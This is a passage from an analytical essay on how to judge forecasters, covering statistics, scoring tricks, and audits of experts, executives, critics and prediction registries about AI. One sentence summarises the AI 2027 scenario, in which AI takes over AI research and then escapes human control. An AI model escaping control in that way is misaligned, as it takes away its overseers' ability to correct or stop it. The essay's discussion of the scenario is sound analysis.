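A registry that records only hits and misses would omit other useful information in Christiano's post. He wrote beforehand that an AI winning a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. He also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem in any of those years, and included a rule for identifying that problem. He gave gold a higher probability because some years' problems happen to suit machines and the AI would have four attempts. In 2025 the hardest problem was the sixth, and no AI solved it.

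He was right to worry about that. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the 2025 contest had an unusual mix of one extremely hard problem and five easy or medium ones, and the AI systems solved just enough for gold. With different problems, the same systems might have scored above or below the gold cutoff, although the cutoff also falls when problems are harder. Christiano originally said that anyone who had trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. After a commenter objected that neither had thought about the question for long, he moved this to a footnote and said it would be reasonable not to update much, which seems the better reading of one bit of evidence.

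### How many forecasts separate skill from luck?

Suppose an executive's forecasts come true 70% of the time, and a critic wants to know if that is really better than 60%. Over *n* independent forecasts, the standard error of a success rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). By the usual convention, a difference is worth taking seriously if it is at least two standard errors. For a gap of ten percentage points, the critic therefore needs *n* = 4*p*(1 − *p*)/0.1² forecasts, which is 84 if *p* is 0.7 and 96 if *p* is 0.6. Distinguishing 70% from the 50% expected from coin-flipping takes only 21 to 25 forecasts, because doubling the gap divides the number needed by four.

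Even with 80 to 100 forecasts, a forecaster whose true accuracy is 70% would pass the test only about half the time, since the observed rate is as likely to fall below 70% as above it. Passing four times in five takes about 180 forecasts. Comparing two executives who answered different questions takes about 180 forecasts from each just to reach the two-standard-error mark, because luck affects both records.

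Lack of independence is an even bigger problem for forecasts about AI. An executive who predicts that AI will write software, discover drugs, replace call centres and double productivity by 2028 is mostly repeating one bet on fast progress. If the outcomes of 20 forecasts have an average pairwise correlation of 0.3, the forecasts carry about as much information as three independent ones (20/(1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 3). Witkowski and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where every question is a copy of the first, no contest can reliably find the best forecaster, however many questions it includes.

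Hardly any executive has made 80 gradable forecasts, let alone 80 independent ones. The AI Forecast Ledger may be a useful archive, but its five settled verdicts belong to five different people, so nobody can use it yet to tell which of them forecasts well.

Scoring probabilities gives more information per answer than counting hits, but short records are still unreliable. With about 1,500 questions, Li and colleagues still had a margin of error of about 0.01 on each model's Brier score. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so for 15 similar questions it would be about 0.1, three times the best Claude model's advantage over the base rate. Giving everyone the same questions helps because much of the luck cancels out. Li and colleagues could detect a difference of 0.009 between two Claude versions that way.

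Large tournaments can meet these requirements. In the US intelligence tournament that began in 2011, forecasters faced more than 200 questions, and the Good Judgment Project put its top 2% each year into elite teams. Tetlock and colleagues found that these "superforecasters" did not fall back toward the average from one year to the next, although some experts had expected them to once their luck ran out. A lucky streak is therefore a poor explanation for their later success, though part of it may have come from good teammates or from the flattering label. Tetlock and colleagues left open how well ordinary forecasters would have done with the same treatment. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) includes consistently strong results in its definition of skill.

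### Easy questions and safe probabilities

Forecasters can improve their average score by adding easy predictions, without getting better at forecasting. Suppose an executive calls ten events 90% likely and only five happen, giving him a Brier score of 0.41. He then adds forty near-certainties, such as that his company will still exist next month, calls each 90% likely, and they all happen. Now 45 of the 50 events have happened, so his calibration is perfect and his Brier score has improved to 0.09.

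Murphy's split reveals the trick. Because 90% of the events happened, uncertainty is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which equals his score. His resolution is zero, meaning he did no better than someone who knew only how often the events on his list happened.

Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, point out that the usual scoring rules don't account for which questions a person chose to answer. The standard remedy is a relative score, which subtracts the crowd's score on the same question, so an easy question adds almost nothing. Good Judgment Open reports one alongside the ordinary Brier score. The comparison should use the crowd's forecast from the same day, because otherwise people can gain an advantage by waiting until the answer is nearly obvious. Relative scores can't be calculated for most remarks by ministers and executives, because no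 crowd was forecasting the same thing.

Whoever writes the questions can game the score in the same way on a larger scale. In the forum discussion *Superforecasters learning to choose easier questions*, a participant suggests that a forecasting firm could build its reputation by learning to pose questions that look harder than they are. A relative score still works if the outside crowd recognizes how easy the questions are. But if the firm advertises only its raw accuracy, a customer has little basis for judging its skill. Using an independent question writer, as in the intelligence tournament, solves most of this but means giving up control over what the questions cover. Scores can vary a lot by topic. One Claude model in Li and colleagues' study scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports, though there were only 34 geopolitical questions.

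Forecasters can also score well by staying near the base rate, such as by always predicting "no rain" in Phoenix. If 2% of banks fail in a typical year, a regulator who says 2% for every bank gets a Brier score of about 0.02. To correct for this, graders can compute a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the score from always forecasting the base rate. The regulator's skill score is zero, while the best Claude model in the Polymarket test gets 1 − 0.183/0.216, or about 15%.

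That remedy depends on having a defensible base rate. Li and colleagues calculated theirs from the outcomes, which no forecaster could have known in advance. For the Olympiad bet, the obvious base rate was zero, because no AI had ever won gold. A forecaster who used it would have received the worst possible Brier score. Christiano noted that there was also almost no trend to extrapolate. When there is no agreed base rate, it is safer to compare forecasters with each other than with an invented benchmark.

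### Contests with one winner

Proper scoring rules encourage honesty if forecasters care about their own average score, but most contests give the prize to whoever finishes first. Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. Reporting 95% instead would worsen her expected Brier score from 0.16 to about 0.18, but she would then win if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

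Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, found that people who want to beat a rival should typically push their reported probabilities toward 0 or 1. Their model also shows that well-calibrated forecasters can look overconfident because they are competing. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games told an interviewer that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

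Organisers could pay each forecaster according to his or her score, but that is expensive and dull. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, proposed paying each person the difference between his or her score and the others' average, which keeps honesty optimal while rewarding the better forecasters. If there can be only one prize, Witkowski and colleagues prove that no fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly the best policy. Their answer is a lottery. With *n* forecasters, each starts with a 1/*n* chance of winning, and forecaster *i*'s chance becomes

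1/*n* + (1/*n*)(*R*ᵢ − the others' average *R*),

where *R* is 1 minus the Brier score. In the example with two honest forecasters, if the event happens, the one who said 80% still has a 48.5% chance of the prize and the other has 51.5%. Neither gains by exaggerating. The drawback is that the best forecaster can never have more than a 2/*n* chance, so with 100 entrants luck decides almost everything. In a second version, the organisers hold a separate lottery for each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most. Given enough questions, the best forecaster almost surely wins, but only if the questions are independent.

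Exaggeration does not always hurt the people who use the forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones, although more refined methods of combining forecasts can make good use of honest reports. But exaggeration ruins the individual records that accountability depends on. Pundits and executives also usually compete for attention or investment, which no one will award by lottery.

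### Praise for whoever called the crash

After a crisis, journalists look for the person who predicted it. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgment. They support this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts from a *Wall Street Journal* survey. People who "overreact to signals", as NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* puts it, make a disproportionate share of extreme forecasts of every kind, so they also correctly predict more of the rare events.

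Checking forecasts only in years when a crash happened can make the worse forecaster look better. Suppose a financial crash happens in one year out of ten. A gloomy economist puts the chance of a crash at 90% every year, and a sober one puts it at 10%. In the crash years alone, the gloomy economist has a Brier score of 0.01 and the sober one 0.81, where lower is better. Over all years, the gloomy economist scores 0.73 and the sober one 0.09.

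*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) reports a simulation comparing two forecasters. The "ideal" forecaster knew everything that could be known about each outcome, and the "extremist" had the same knowledge but always added a large fixed amount to the forecast. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the ideal forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. In the most extreme 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12. This reversal occurs only when events are hard to predict, which is also when people most want someone to predict them.

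The same distortion appears in real forecasts of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. In the quarters with unusually high inflation, taken alone, all four statistical models appeared worse at predicting the current quarter than a quarter one year ahead, which makes no sense. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that if nobody checks forecasts unless disaster strikes, forecasters have an incentive to predict disaster because they risk nothing by doing so.

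The remedy for choosing cases by their outcomes is to score every forecast, including those for years when nothing happened. It is also fair to select by forecast, for example by taking every time an economist gave a crash at least a 90% chance and counting how many crashes followed. Both methods require a full record, which nobody has kept for most pundits. In debates about AI, people on every side can choose cases after learning how they came out. An enthusiast can collect surprising breakthroughs, and a sceptic can collect missed deadlines.

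The Brier score treats errors of the same size alike, and some people object that a missed catastrophe is worse than a false alarm. But Lerch and colleagues explain that giving extra weight to forecasts that preceded a disaster, or any other weighting based on the outcome, destroys the incentive for honesty. Statisticians have built proper scores that emphasise extremes without this flaw, though in Lerch and colleagues' tests they were seldom better than ordinary ones at telling good forecasts from bad. It is simpler to leave the score alone and let the decision-maker weigh the harm from each kind of error. An official who thinks being unprepared for a crisis would be twenty times as bad as preparing needlessly should prepare whenever the probability of a crisis exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. A forecaster who believes the probability is 6% can then say so, and the official still has good reason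 to prepare.

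## How accurate have confident public figures been?

Almost no public figure has a complete record of their forecasts, so some researchers have asked experts to predict events, then waited for the outcomes. Others have searched old columns, transcripts and posts for predictions. This comes closer to what public figures say, but researchers have to decide which statements count as predictions.

### Tetlock's 284 experts

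Tetlock's study of expert political judgment ran from 1984 to 2003. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) describes the participants as economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists whose work involved some forecasting. Each question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the expert divided ten points among them by likelihood. Gardner and Tetlock count about 28,000 predictions. WNYC Studios reports more than 82,000, probably because it counted each prediction's three probabilities separately.

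Tetlock compared the experts with several mechanical rules and with a "dart-throwing chimpanzee" that gave each outcome a one-in-three chance. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* lists the results from his book on a scale where the average expert scores zero and higher is better.

| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models using past values of several variables | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation of each case's recent trend | 0.035 |
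| Aggressive extrapolation of each case's recent trend | 0.025 |
| "Foxes" | 0.015 |
| Average expert | 0 |
| "Chimpanzee" (equal chances) | −0.01 |
| "Hedgehogs" | −0.025 |
| Base rates from the recent past | −0.025 to −0.045 |

In the study, simple rules beat the experts only when they extended each case's own trend, although people often summarise the result without that qualification. Rules based on how often each outcome had recently occurred did worse than both the experts and random guessing. A rule based on how often each outcome occurred over the whole study period matched the experts, but nobody could have known those frequencies in advance.

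Tetlock borrowed the table's terms "fox" and "hedgehog" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to name two styles of thinking. Hedgehogs apply one big idea everywhere and often call things certain or impossible. Foxes draw on many sources and say "however" a lot. Ideology, qualifications and access to classified information made no clear difference to accuracy, but thinking style did. When events surprised them, foxes changed their probabilities by about 59% of the amount that probability theory prescribed and hedgehogs by only 19%, according to Collins in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. Hedgehogs were also less accurate inside their own specialism than outside it.

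Foxes' accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level when Tetlock asked some experts to split a question, such as whether Canada would break up, into many detailed scenarios and give each a probability. The foxes' probabilities added up to 2.09 instead of 1. Hedgehogs were also much more accurate as a group than individually. The average of their forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', because the hedgehogs' extreme errors cancelled out. A television audience that hears one hedgehog at a time gets little benefit from this averaging.

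Tetlock also found that better-known experts tended to be less accurate. Overcoming Bias describes this link as mild and reports that none of the differences in background, including fame, was statistically significant. A producer who books the most famous guest is therefore probably not choosing a much worse forecaster. The evidence that fame doesn't indicate accuracy is stronger than the evidence that it indicates inaccuracy.

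The economist Bryan Caplan argues that the study was unfair to experts. The questions were difficult, and offering only three answers kept random guessing from producing absurd forecasts, such as growth of a million per cent. He thinks experts would have beaten random guessing by more on questions that are easy for anyone who knows the subject. In support, Collins points out that Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts, which summaries of the book seldom mention. The experts also answered anonymously with nothing at stake, and many probably gave their answers little thought. Still, none of this excuses them for doing worse than a rule that extends past trends. Tetlock also found that they could hardly beat chance on events more than about a year away, and most big public forecasts about technology concern events further away than that.

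### Columnists and politicians in 2008

In *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, Donaldson, Doubleday and three other students at Hamilton College in New York State studied forecasts that people had volunteered in public. They drew 25 names at random from the most widely read American columnists and the most frequent guests on Sunday political programmes, and added the columnist George Will. They searched a sample of each person's columns and television appearances from September 2007 to December 2008, a period that included a presidential election, and found 472 predictions to check.

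A correct prediction earned one point, a wrong one lost a point and a hedge earned nothing. The students divided the total by the number of predictions and multiplied by ten, so scores could range from −10 to 10. The economist Paul Krugman had the highest score, 8.2, with 15 correct predictions, one wrong and one hedged.

Six people did significantly better than a coin flip, four did significantly worse, and the results for the other 16 were inconclusive. Hamilton College announced that most of the 26 were no more accurate than a coin flip, but the data don't support a claim that strong. The average sample was only 18 predictions per person, and several people had ten or fewer. It takes at least 21 predictions to distinguish a forecaster who is right 70% of the time from a coin flip. George Will had the largest sample, 48 predictions, and scored 0.83.

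The statistics have other problems. For each person, the students calculated the chance of getting exactly that number right by guessing, whereas the standard test uses the chance of doing at least that well. They called their method conservative, but it makes luck look less likely. Under the standard test, allowing for results in either direction, the columnist Maureen Dowd and Treasury Secretary Hank Paulson narrowly drop out of the six. The abstract also lists the columnist Kathleen Parker as better than a coin flip, although she made only six predictions and could easily have done as well by guessing.

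A coin flip is a poor benchmark because many of the predictions were much more than 50% likely to come true. Dowd got credit for predicting that many American troops would stay in Iraq for a long time, and David Brooks for predicting new oversight of the economy. The coin test also lowered scores by counting hedges as failures, so a cautious speaker could do worse than a coin without being wrong very often.

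Hamilton College's summary of the study lists three factors associated with wrong predictions: having a law degree, being conservative, and making conditional predictions. The students link the first to Tetlock's hedgehogs, since lawyers learn to argue one side. But only eight of the 26 people studied had law degrees, and the analysis of overall scores used nine variables for those 26 people, which makes it easy to find patterns that aren't there. The political finding is more simply explained by the 2008 election, which Democrats won heavily, because politicians mostly predicted victory for their own side. Liberals still scored higher when the students removed predictions about the November election, but the study covered a single period that went well for one party, and the students doubted that the result would hold in others.

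### Finance chiefs and the stock market

Chief financial officers (CFOs) answering a confidential survey have no audience to please, unlike politicians and columnists, so their errors are harder to attribute to showmanship. Since the early 2000s, researchers at Duke University have asked CFOs every quarter what the American stock market will return over the next year. The CFOs also give a low figure that they think the return has a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure that they think it has a 10% chance of exceeding. If CFOs were well calibrated, the actual return would land between the two figures 80% of the time.

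In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey examined more than 13,300 forecasts made by CFOs over ten years. Each forecast gave a range that the CFO was 80% confident would contain the stock market's return over the next year. The actual return fell inside the range 36% of the time. CFOs who gave overly narrow ranges for the market tended to do the same for their own companies' investments, and their companies invested and borrowed more. The sample is effectively much smaller than 13,300, because everyone who answered in a given quarter was forecasting the same return, and ten years contain only ten separate one-year returns, including the 2008 crash. But the gap between 80% and 36% is too large to be explained by one bad year.

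In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Michael Boutros and colleagues later followed individual CFOs through repeated surveys. The CFOs' central forecasts were about right on average, but they were too confident in them. After a return fell outside their range, CFOs widened the next range considerably, but not by enough. José María Barrero (2022) found a similar pattern in a separate survey of managers. Their sales forecasts were not too optimistic on average, but they underestimated how much sales could swing.

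More recent work on the Duke survey suggests that part of an executive's outlook is personal. Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, used a language model to predict how optimistic particular CFOs would say they were about the economy, and checked the predictions against 6,075 real answers. The CFO's own earlier answers improved the predictions more than any other information the model received. This doesn't show whether the optimism was justified, but it is a reason to compare executives' forecasts with their own past ones.

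### Musk's moving dates

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, has made more forecasts with specific dates than most executives. In 2015 he expected fully autonomous cars in about two years. In 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. None of these forecasts came true. Tesla started a small robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in each car. A month later Musk said such services would probably reach half the US population by the end of that year, but they did not. Some of these statements have led to lawsuits.

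His forecasts about AI have followed a similar course. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus quotes his April 2024 guess that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". AI had not reached that level by the end of 2025. Kokotajlo, who fears rapid progress and has no reason to play it down, told the Senate in September 2026 that the companies were still racing towards AI better than the best humans at everything.

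On August 31, 2026, Musk wrote that by the end of 2027 AI would be superhuman at "anything digital" that doesn't involve "shaping atoms". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, considers this Musk's earlier forecast with a new date. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), Marcus says he offered Musk a million-dollar bet both times and got no reply.

The 2024 and 2026 forecasts differ more than Marcus acknowledges. The newer one excludes physical work, omits the words "my guess" and "probably", and has a slightly shorter horizon, 16 months instead of 20. On the intelligence agencies' scale, "probable" means 55–80%, which would give the 2024 forecast a Brier score of 0.30 to 0.64. If Musk meant the 2026 forecast as a near-certainty and it fails, it will score close to 1.

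In 2024, Musk said AI would probably exceed all humans combined in five years, or by about 2029. In July 2026 he again said about five years, which moved the date to about 2031, according to *Elon Musk* (2026), the Hungarian newspaper Népszava's account of an interview with *The Economist*.

News reports make this record harder to follow. Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026) summarised the August forecast as covering "nearly all" kinds of digital work, which is easier to satisfy than "anything". Three weeks later, *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026), published on a Russian technology site, reported that Musk expected AI to surpass people in all fields by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest. Someone grading the forecast in 2028 could find a version to support almost any verdict, so the original post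 is worth saving now.

### An audit of a sceptic

Ed Zitron, a writer and podcaster who also runs a public relations firm, has argued for years that generative AI has stopped improving and that the business behind it will collapse. In 2026 the programmer Dan Luu checked Zitron's record in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* and concluded that he had been wrong about "roughly everything", on both AI's abilities and its finances.

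In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025, to $201 billion, and its operating profit rose 20%. He also said Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini assistant was so unrealistic that the chief executive should lose his job over it. Gemini reached 750 million by the deadline. Luu gives particular weight to this kind of language. A person who calls a target absurd is claiming to be nearly certain, and forecasts made with that much confidence should almost never be wrong.

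Luu started after seeing a Reddit post that mocked Zitron's failed predictions. He couldn't tell whether its author had chosen them fairly, so he asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions without specifying right or wrong ones. He then read the posts it linked to and discarded predictions that were untestable or that ChatGPT had misread. This is better than choosing from memory, but using ChatGPT could still bias the list. Its maker, OpenAI, is one of the companies whose collapse Zitron has discussed, and Luu found that ChatGPT's misreadings usually turned a prediction into one that had failed. He corrected the misreadings he noticed, but a reader can't tell which successful predictions ChatGPT left out.

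The choice of which predictions to discard also affects the result. The Reddit post said Zitron had wrongly predicted that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. He had actually written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu left this prediction out as close to a tautology, since a company that loses money has few other choices. That is defensible, but it removes a correct prediction from the record of someone Luu plainly dislikes reading. Luu also says that the post almost certainly contains several errors.

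The Gemini and Meta forecasts were still wrong. Zitron's later predictions also suggest that audits may encourage forecasters to make claims that are harder to test. Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* notes that Luu found wrong predictions up to November 2025, and that most later predictions were untestable or not yet due. Zitron wrote that attaching dates to predictions wasn't very useful.

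### Superforecasters and specialists

Musk and Zitron both gain attention by being bold, but participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had good reason to be careful. The institute, which Tetlock helped found, recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI and other fields to estimate long-term risks to humanity. It also included some questions that would resolve within a few years, and in 2025 it checked those forecasts. This table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the AI progress that then occurred.

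| Question | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists' estimate for the Olympiad was close to Christiano's. The superforecasters gave a far lower one and received a penalty of 5.4 bits, compared with 3.5 for the specialists. On all four questions, both groups predicted far slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters, who had the best records in geopolitics, predicted the slowest.

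Superforecasters developed their skills on questions where the status quo tends to continue. Donaldson and colleagues summarise Tetlock's book as finding that experts predict too much change, and a forecaster who learns to correct for that will do well on wars and elections. The same habit leads forecasters to badly underestimate a technology that is improving every few months. The four AI questions were close to a single question about the speed of progress, so they don't show that superforecasters are bad forecasters in general. Across all the questions that had resolved, the institute found no clear difference in accuracy between superforecasters and specialists. Both groups were too optimistic about some climate technologies, including cheap hydrogen.

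In 2025 the institute started a standing panel of more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and AI company staff, along with superforecasters, who answer new questions every few months. In the first results, published that November, the specialists and superforecasters mostly agreed. Where they differed, the specialists usually expected faster progress, and the general public expected slower progress than either group. The average specialist gave a 23% chance to the fastest of three scenarios for 2030. Most of these forecasts can't be scored yet, but the superforecasters still tended to expect slower progress than the specialists after the Olympiad result had shown their earlier forecasts to be too slow.

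### The authors of *AI 2027* grade themselves

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI could take over AI research during 2027 and then escape human control. Unlike most warnings, it contains numbers that readers can check along the way. In early 2026 the authors reviewed its predictions for 2025 and judged that progress on the measurable items had run at about 65% of the predicted speed, and that most of the descriptive predictions were on track.

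They deserve credit for publishing a grade below 100%, but they wrote the predictions, chose how to combine them and judged the results themselves. The grade also covers only the first nine months of the scenario, which were closest to what people already expected, and not the dramatic events that come later.

AI 2027 describes one likely path, though critics sometimes treat its title as a flat forecast. When it was published, Kokotajlo's own median was 2028 and some co-authors expected the change later still, so a miss in 2027 would not by itself show poor calibration. In the scenario, AI automates AI research about 30 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's speed, that would take 46 months and end in early 2029, close to Kokotajlo's present estimate of a 50% chance by the end of 2028. This calculation is crude because progress in the scenario speeds up over time.

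### Who chose the claims, and which way they missed

| Record | Who chose the claims, and when | Who graded them | How they missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock's experts | Researcher, in advance | Researcher | Expected too much change |
| Hamilton's 26 commentators | Students, afterwards, from sampled texts | Students | Not measured |
| Finance chiefs | Researchers, in advance | Market data | Ranges too narrow |
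| Musk | Mostly critics, afterwards | Mostly critics | Too early |
| Zitron | ChatGPT and Luu, afterwards | Luu | Expected decline that didn't come |
| Superforecasters and specialists on AI | Institute, in advance | Institute | Too late |
| *AI 2027* | Its authors, in advance | Its authors | Too early |

A forecaster's measured accuracy can depend heavily on who chooses and grades the predictions. The futurist Ray Kurzweil is often said to have an accuracy of 86%. Luu audited a group of futurists in 2022, taking the names from a Wikipedia list to avoid picking easy targets, and put Kurzweil's accuracy on the same set of predictions at 7%. Sceptics can be just as generous when they grade themselves. In *A brief update*, Marcus says that his December 2022 predictions of mass-produced misinformation and deaths linked to chatbots have come true. They may have, but he chose which predictions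 to revisit. He also reports that AI has solved approximately none of the ten challenges he set it in 2024, a result that needs an independent check.

Of the seven records, only the finance chiefs' has questions fixed in advance and scoring that nobody could influence. It also shows severe overconfidence, so hostile auditors alone don't explain the poor results elsewhere.

Any correction for these misses has to be based on the record of the particular speaker, or at least of people with similar habits, because forecasters miss in different directions. Doubling the time an AI executive predicts something will take would have worked fairly well for Amodei's forecast about code at his own company, but it would have been useless for Musk's robotaxi forecasts. It would have made the superforecasters' forecast about the Olympiad, which was already bad, even worse.

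Supporters of a failed forecaster often say he was right but early. This defence makes sense when the event arrives late, as it did with the code forecast. If he predicted a company's collapse, they can repeat the defence for as long as the company survives, because it could still collapse next year. The defence doesn't work for a claim that AI had stopped improving, because later models are better.

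In 1971 the biologist Paul Ehrlich said he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. Even money implies only a 50% chance, so this miss alone would prove little, but he had also written that India couldn't possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. India's harvests instead grew faster than its population. When asked in 2015 about the 1968 book that made him famous, Ehrlich said his language would be "even more apocalyptic today".

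## Do public registries and bets change how people forecast?

A registry can log forecasts before their outcomes are known, so nobody has to piece together a record like Ehrlich's decades later. People have started several registries since the early 2000s. Some have lapsed, and the newest hold a few dozen entries at most. Nobody appears to have run an experiment on whether being listed makes people forecast more carefully, so the best evidence on behaviour comes from related studies, mostly of fact-checking.

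### Registries and their upkeep

Long Bets, a project of the Long Now Foundation, an American nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, accepts predictions about matters of social or scientific importance that run for at least two years. *The Rules of Long Bets* requires predictors to pay $50 and explain why the subject matters and why they expect to be right. Someone who disagrees can challenge the prediction with a bet, and the money goes to the winner's chosen charity. Avoision's *Long Bets* (2013) adds that only members can propose predictions and that moderators must approve them. These requirements discourage idle guesses, but people list only their own forecasts, so the site omits any that officials or executives choose not to submit.

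Wrong Tomorrow, which Maciej Cegłowski launched in 2009, let visitors submit other people's predictions, with a limit of five years. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Wrong Tomorrow*, welcomed it because a simple list can grow much faster than a betting market. Commenters on his post objected that visitors could submit old predictions, including some that had already failed, and would probably choose the wildest. The economist Robin Hanson suggested showing both when each prediction was made and when it was submitted, so that readers could allow for hindsight. Another commenter expected that if a site ever tracked pundits thoroughly, they would take more care to make their predictions untestable.

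A third site, PunditTracker, covered pundits on television, on radio and in newspapers. Its co-founder Sanjay Ayer explained the idea in *Grading The Predictions Of Pundits*, on the Seattle radio station KUOW. Neither PunditTracker nor Wrong Tomorrow appears to be active now. Someone has to grade a registry's forecasts until the last one falls due, and volunteers often lose interest before then. Long Bets has an income to pay for this work. Gwern explains in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* that the foundation keeps half of the investment growth on the stakes.

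Metaculus, a site where members of the public give probabilities on thousands of questions, also collects quotations from public figures. Users submit each quotation with its date and source, and Metaculus' *Public Figure Predictions* says that three accepted submissions open a page for a new figure. Users can then link the quotation to a forecasting question, ideally one with exactly the same criteria. The link gives the quotation a crowd forecast, which most public remarks lack. However, one of the site's own examples, Joe Biden's statement that he planned to run for re-election, is a poor test of foresight because the decision was mostly up to him.

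The AI Forecast Ledger logs the predictions about AI that its operators consider the "loudest", which favours extreme claims. Its entry for Hinton's radiology forecast dates from June 2026, five years after the forecast fell due. The other four settled forecasts had also fallen due by the end of 2025, so the operators could easily have known the results when they chose the forecasts. The seven open entries will be a fairer test. They include a forecast by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a sceptic about rapid progress, that human-level AI is about a decade away. The operators also save archived copies of their evidence and keep a dated history of changes to the Hinton verdict, and both practices are worth copying.

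| Registry | Who chooses the claims | Who judges | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long Bets | The predictors themselves, subject to approval | The foundation | Still open to new bets in 2022 |
| Wrong Tomorrow | Visitors | The site | Apparently defunct |
| PunditTracker | Probably the site | The site | Apparently defunct |
| Metaculus public figure pages | Users, subject to approval | The linked question's resolution | Described as "experimental"; current upkeep unclear |
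| AI Forecast Ledger | Its operators | Its operators, with AI models checking | Updated in August 2026 |
| Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions | Its maker, with visitors' suggestions | Apparently its maker | Started in 2026 |

### An archive with no place for successes

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), which The Living Library credits to Patrick Grady, holds 37 forecasts going back to 1958. Each is labeled "open" or "closed (falsified)", and there is no category for forecasts that come true. Every closed forecast is therefore a failure, and would be even if AI forecasters as a group were right nine times out of ten. Someone who missed one forecast in twenty would look the same in the archive as someone who made a single forecast and missed.

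The archive is still useful as history. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". Readers who meet a similar claim today can see that eminent people have made it before. But they can't work out how often such claims fail from a list of failures, because nobody has counted the successes.

Some entries in the archive are also goals or commitments rather than forecasts, and others have a more precise deadline than the forecaster gave. Mark Zuckerberg's entry begins "One of our goals", and Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, described something his team was "committed to". Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, wrote about what AI could automate "either now or in the near future", and the archive gave him a deadline of five years. In 2001 Yudkowsky guessed that a self-improving AI would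 take off between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The archive files this under 2010, though the guess had also failed by 2020.

The State of AI Report avoids the selection problem by publishing about ten predictions each year and grading all of them in the next edition. A few journalists have done something similar with probabilities. Astral Codex Ten describes 25 predictions for 2021 by the columnist Matthew Yglesias, who followed the example of three writers at the news site Vox. Metaculus asked its users to forecast some of the same events. Yglesias gave a 70% chance that Israel and Saudi Arabia would establish diplomatic relations that year, while the Metaculus crowd gave 38%. The two countries did not, so he scored 0.49 and the crowd 0.14, where lower is better. He was also 90% sure that core inflation would not go above 3%, and it passed 5%.

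Those scores are a little unfair to Yglesias, because the crowd started two months later and could see his numbers. Astral Codex Ten also objects that such lists have little to do with what a columnist argues the rest of the year, and suggests ending each article with the predictions it implies. That would be more useful than an annual list, since readers could see whether the argument they had just read was right.

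### What a public bet can settle

Two people can make a bet without waiting for anyone to build a registry, and they have to agree on wording, a deadline and a judge before they know the outcome. On December 30, 2024, Gary Marcus made one with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

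- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- answer questions about a new novel, beyond its literal text
- write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
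- write Pulitzer-calibre books
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

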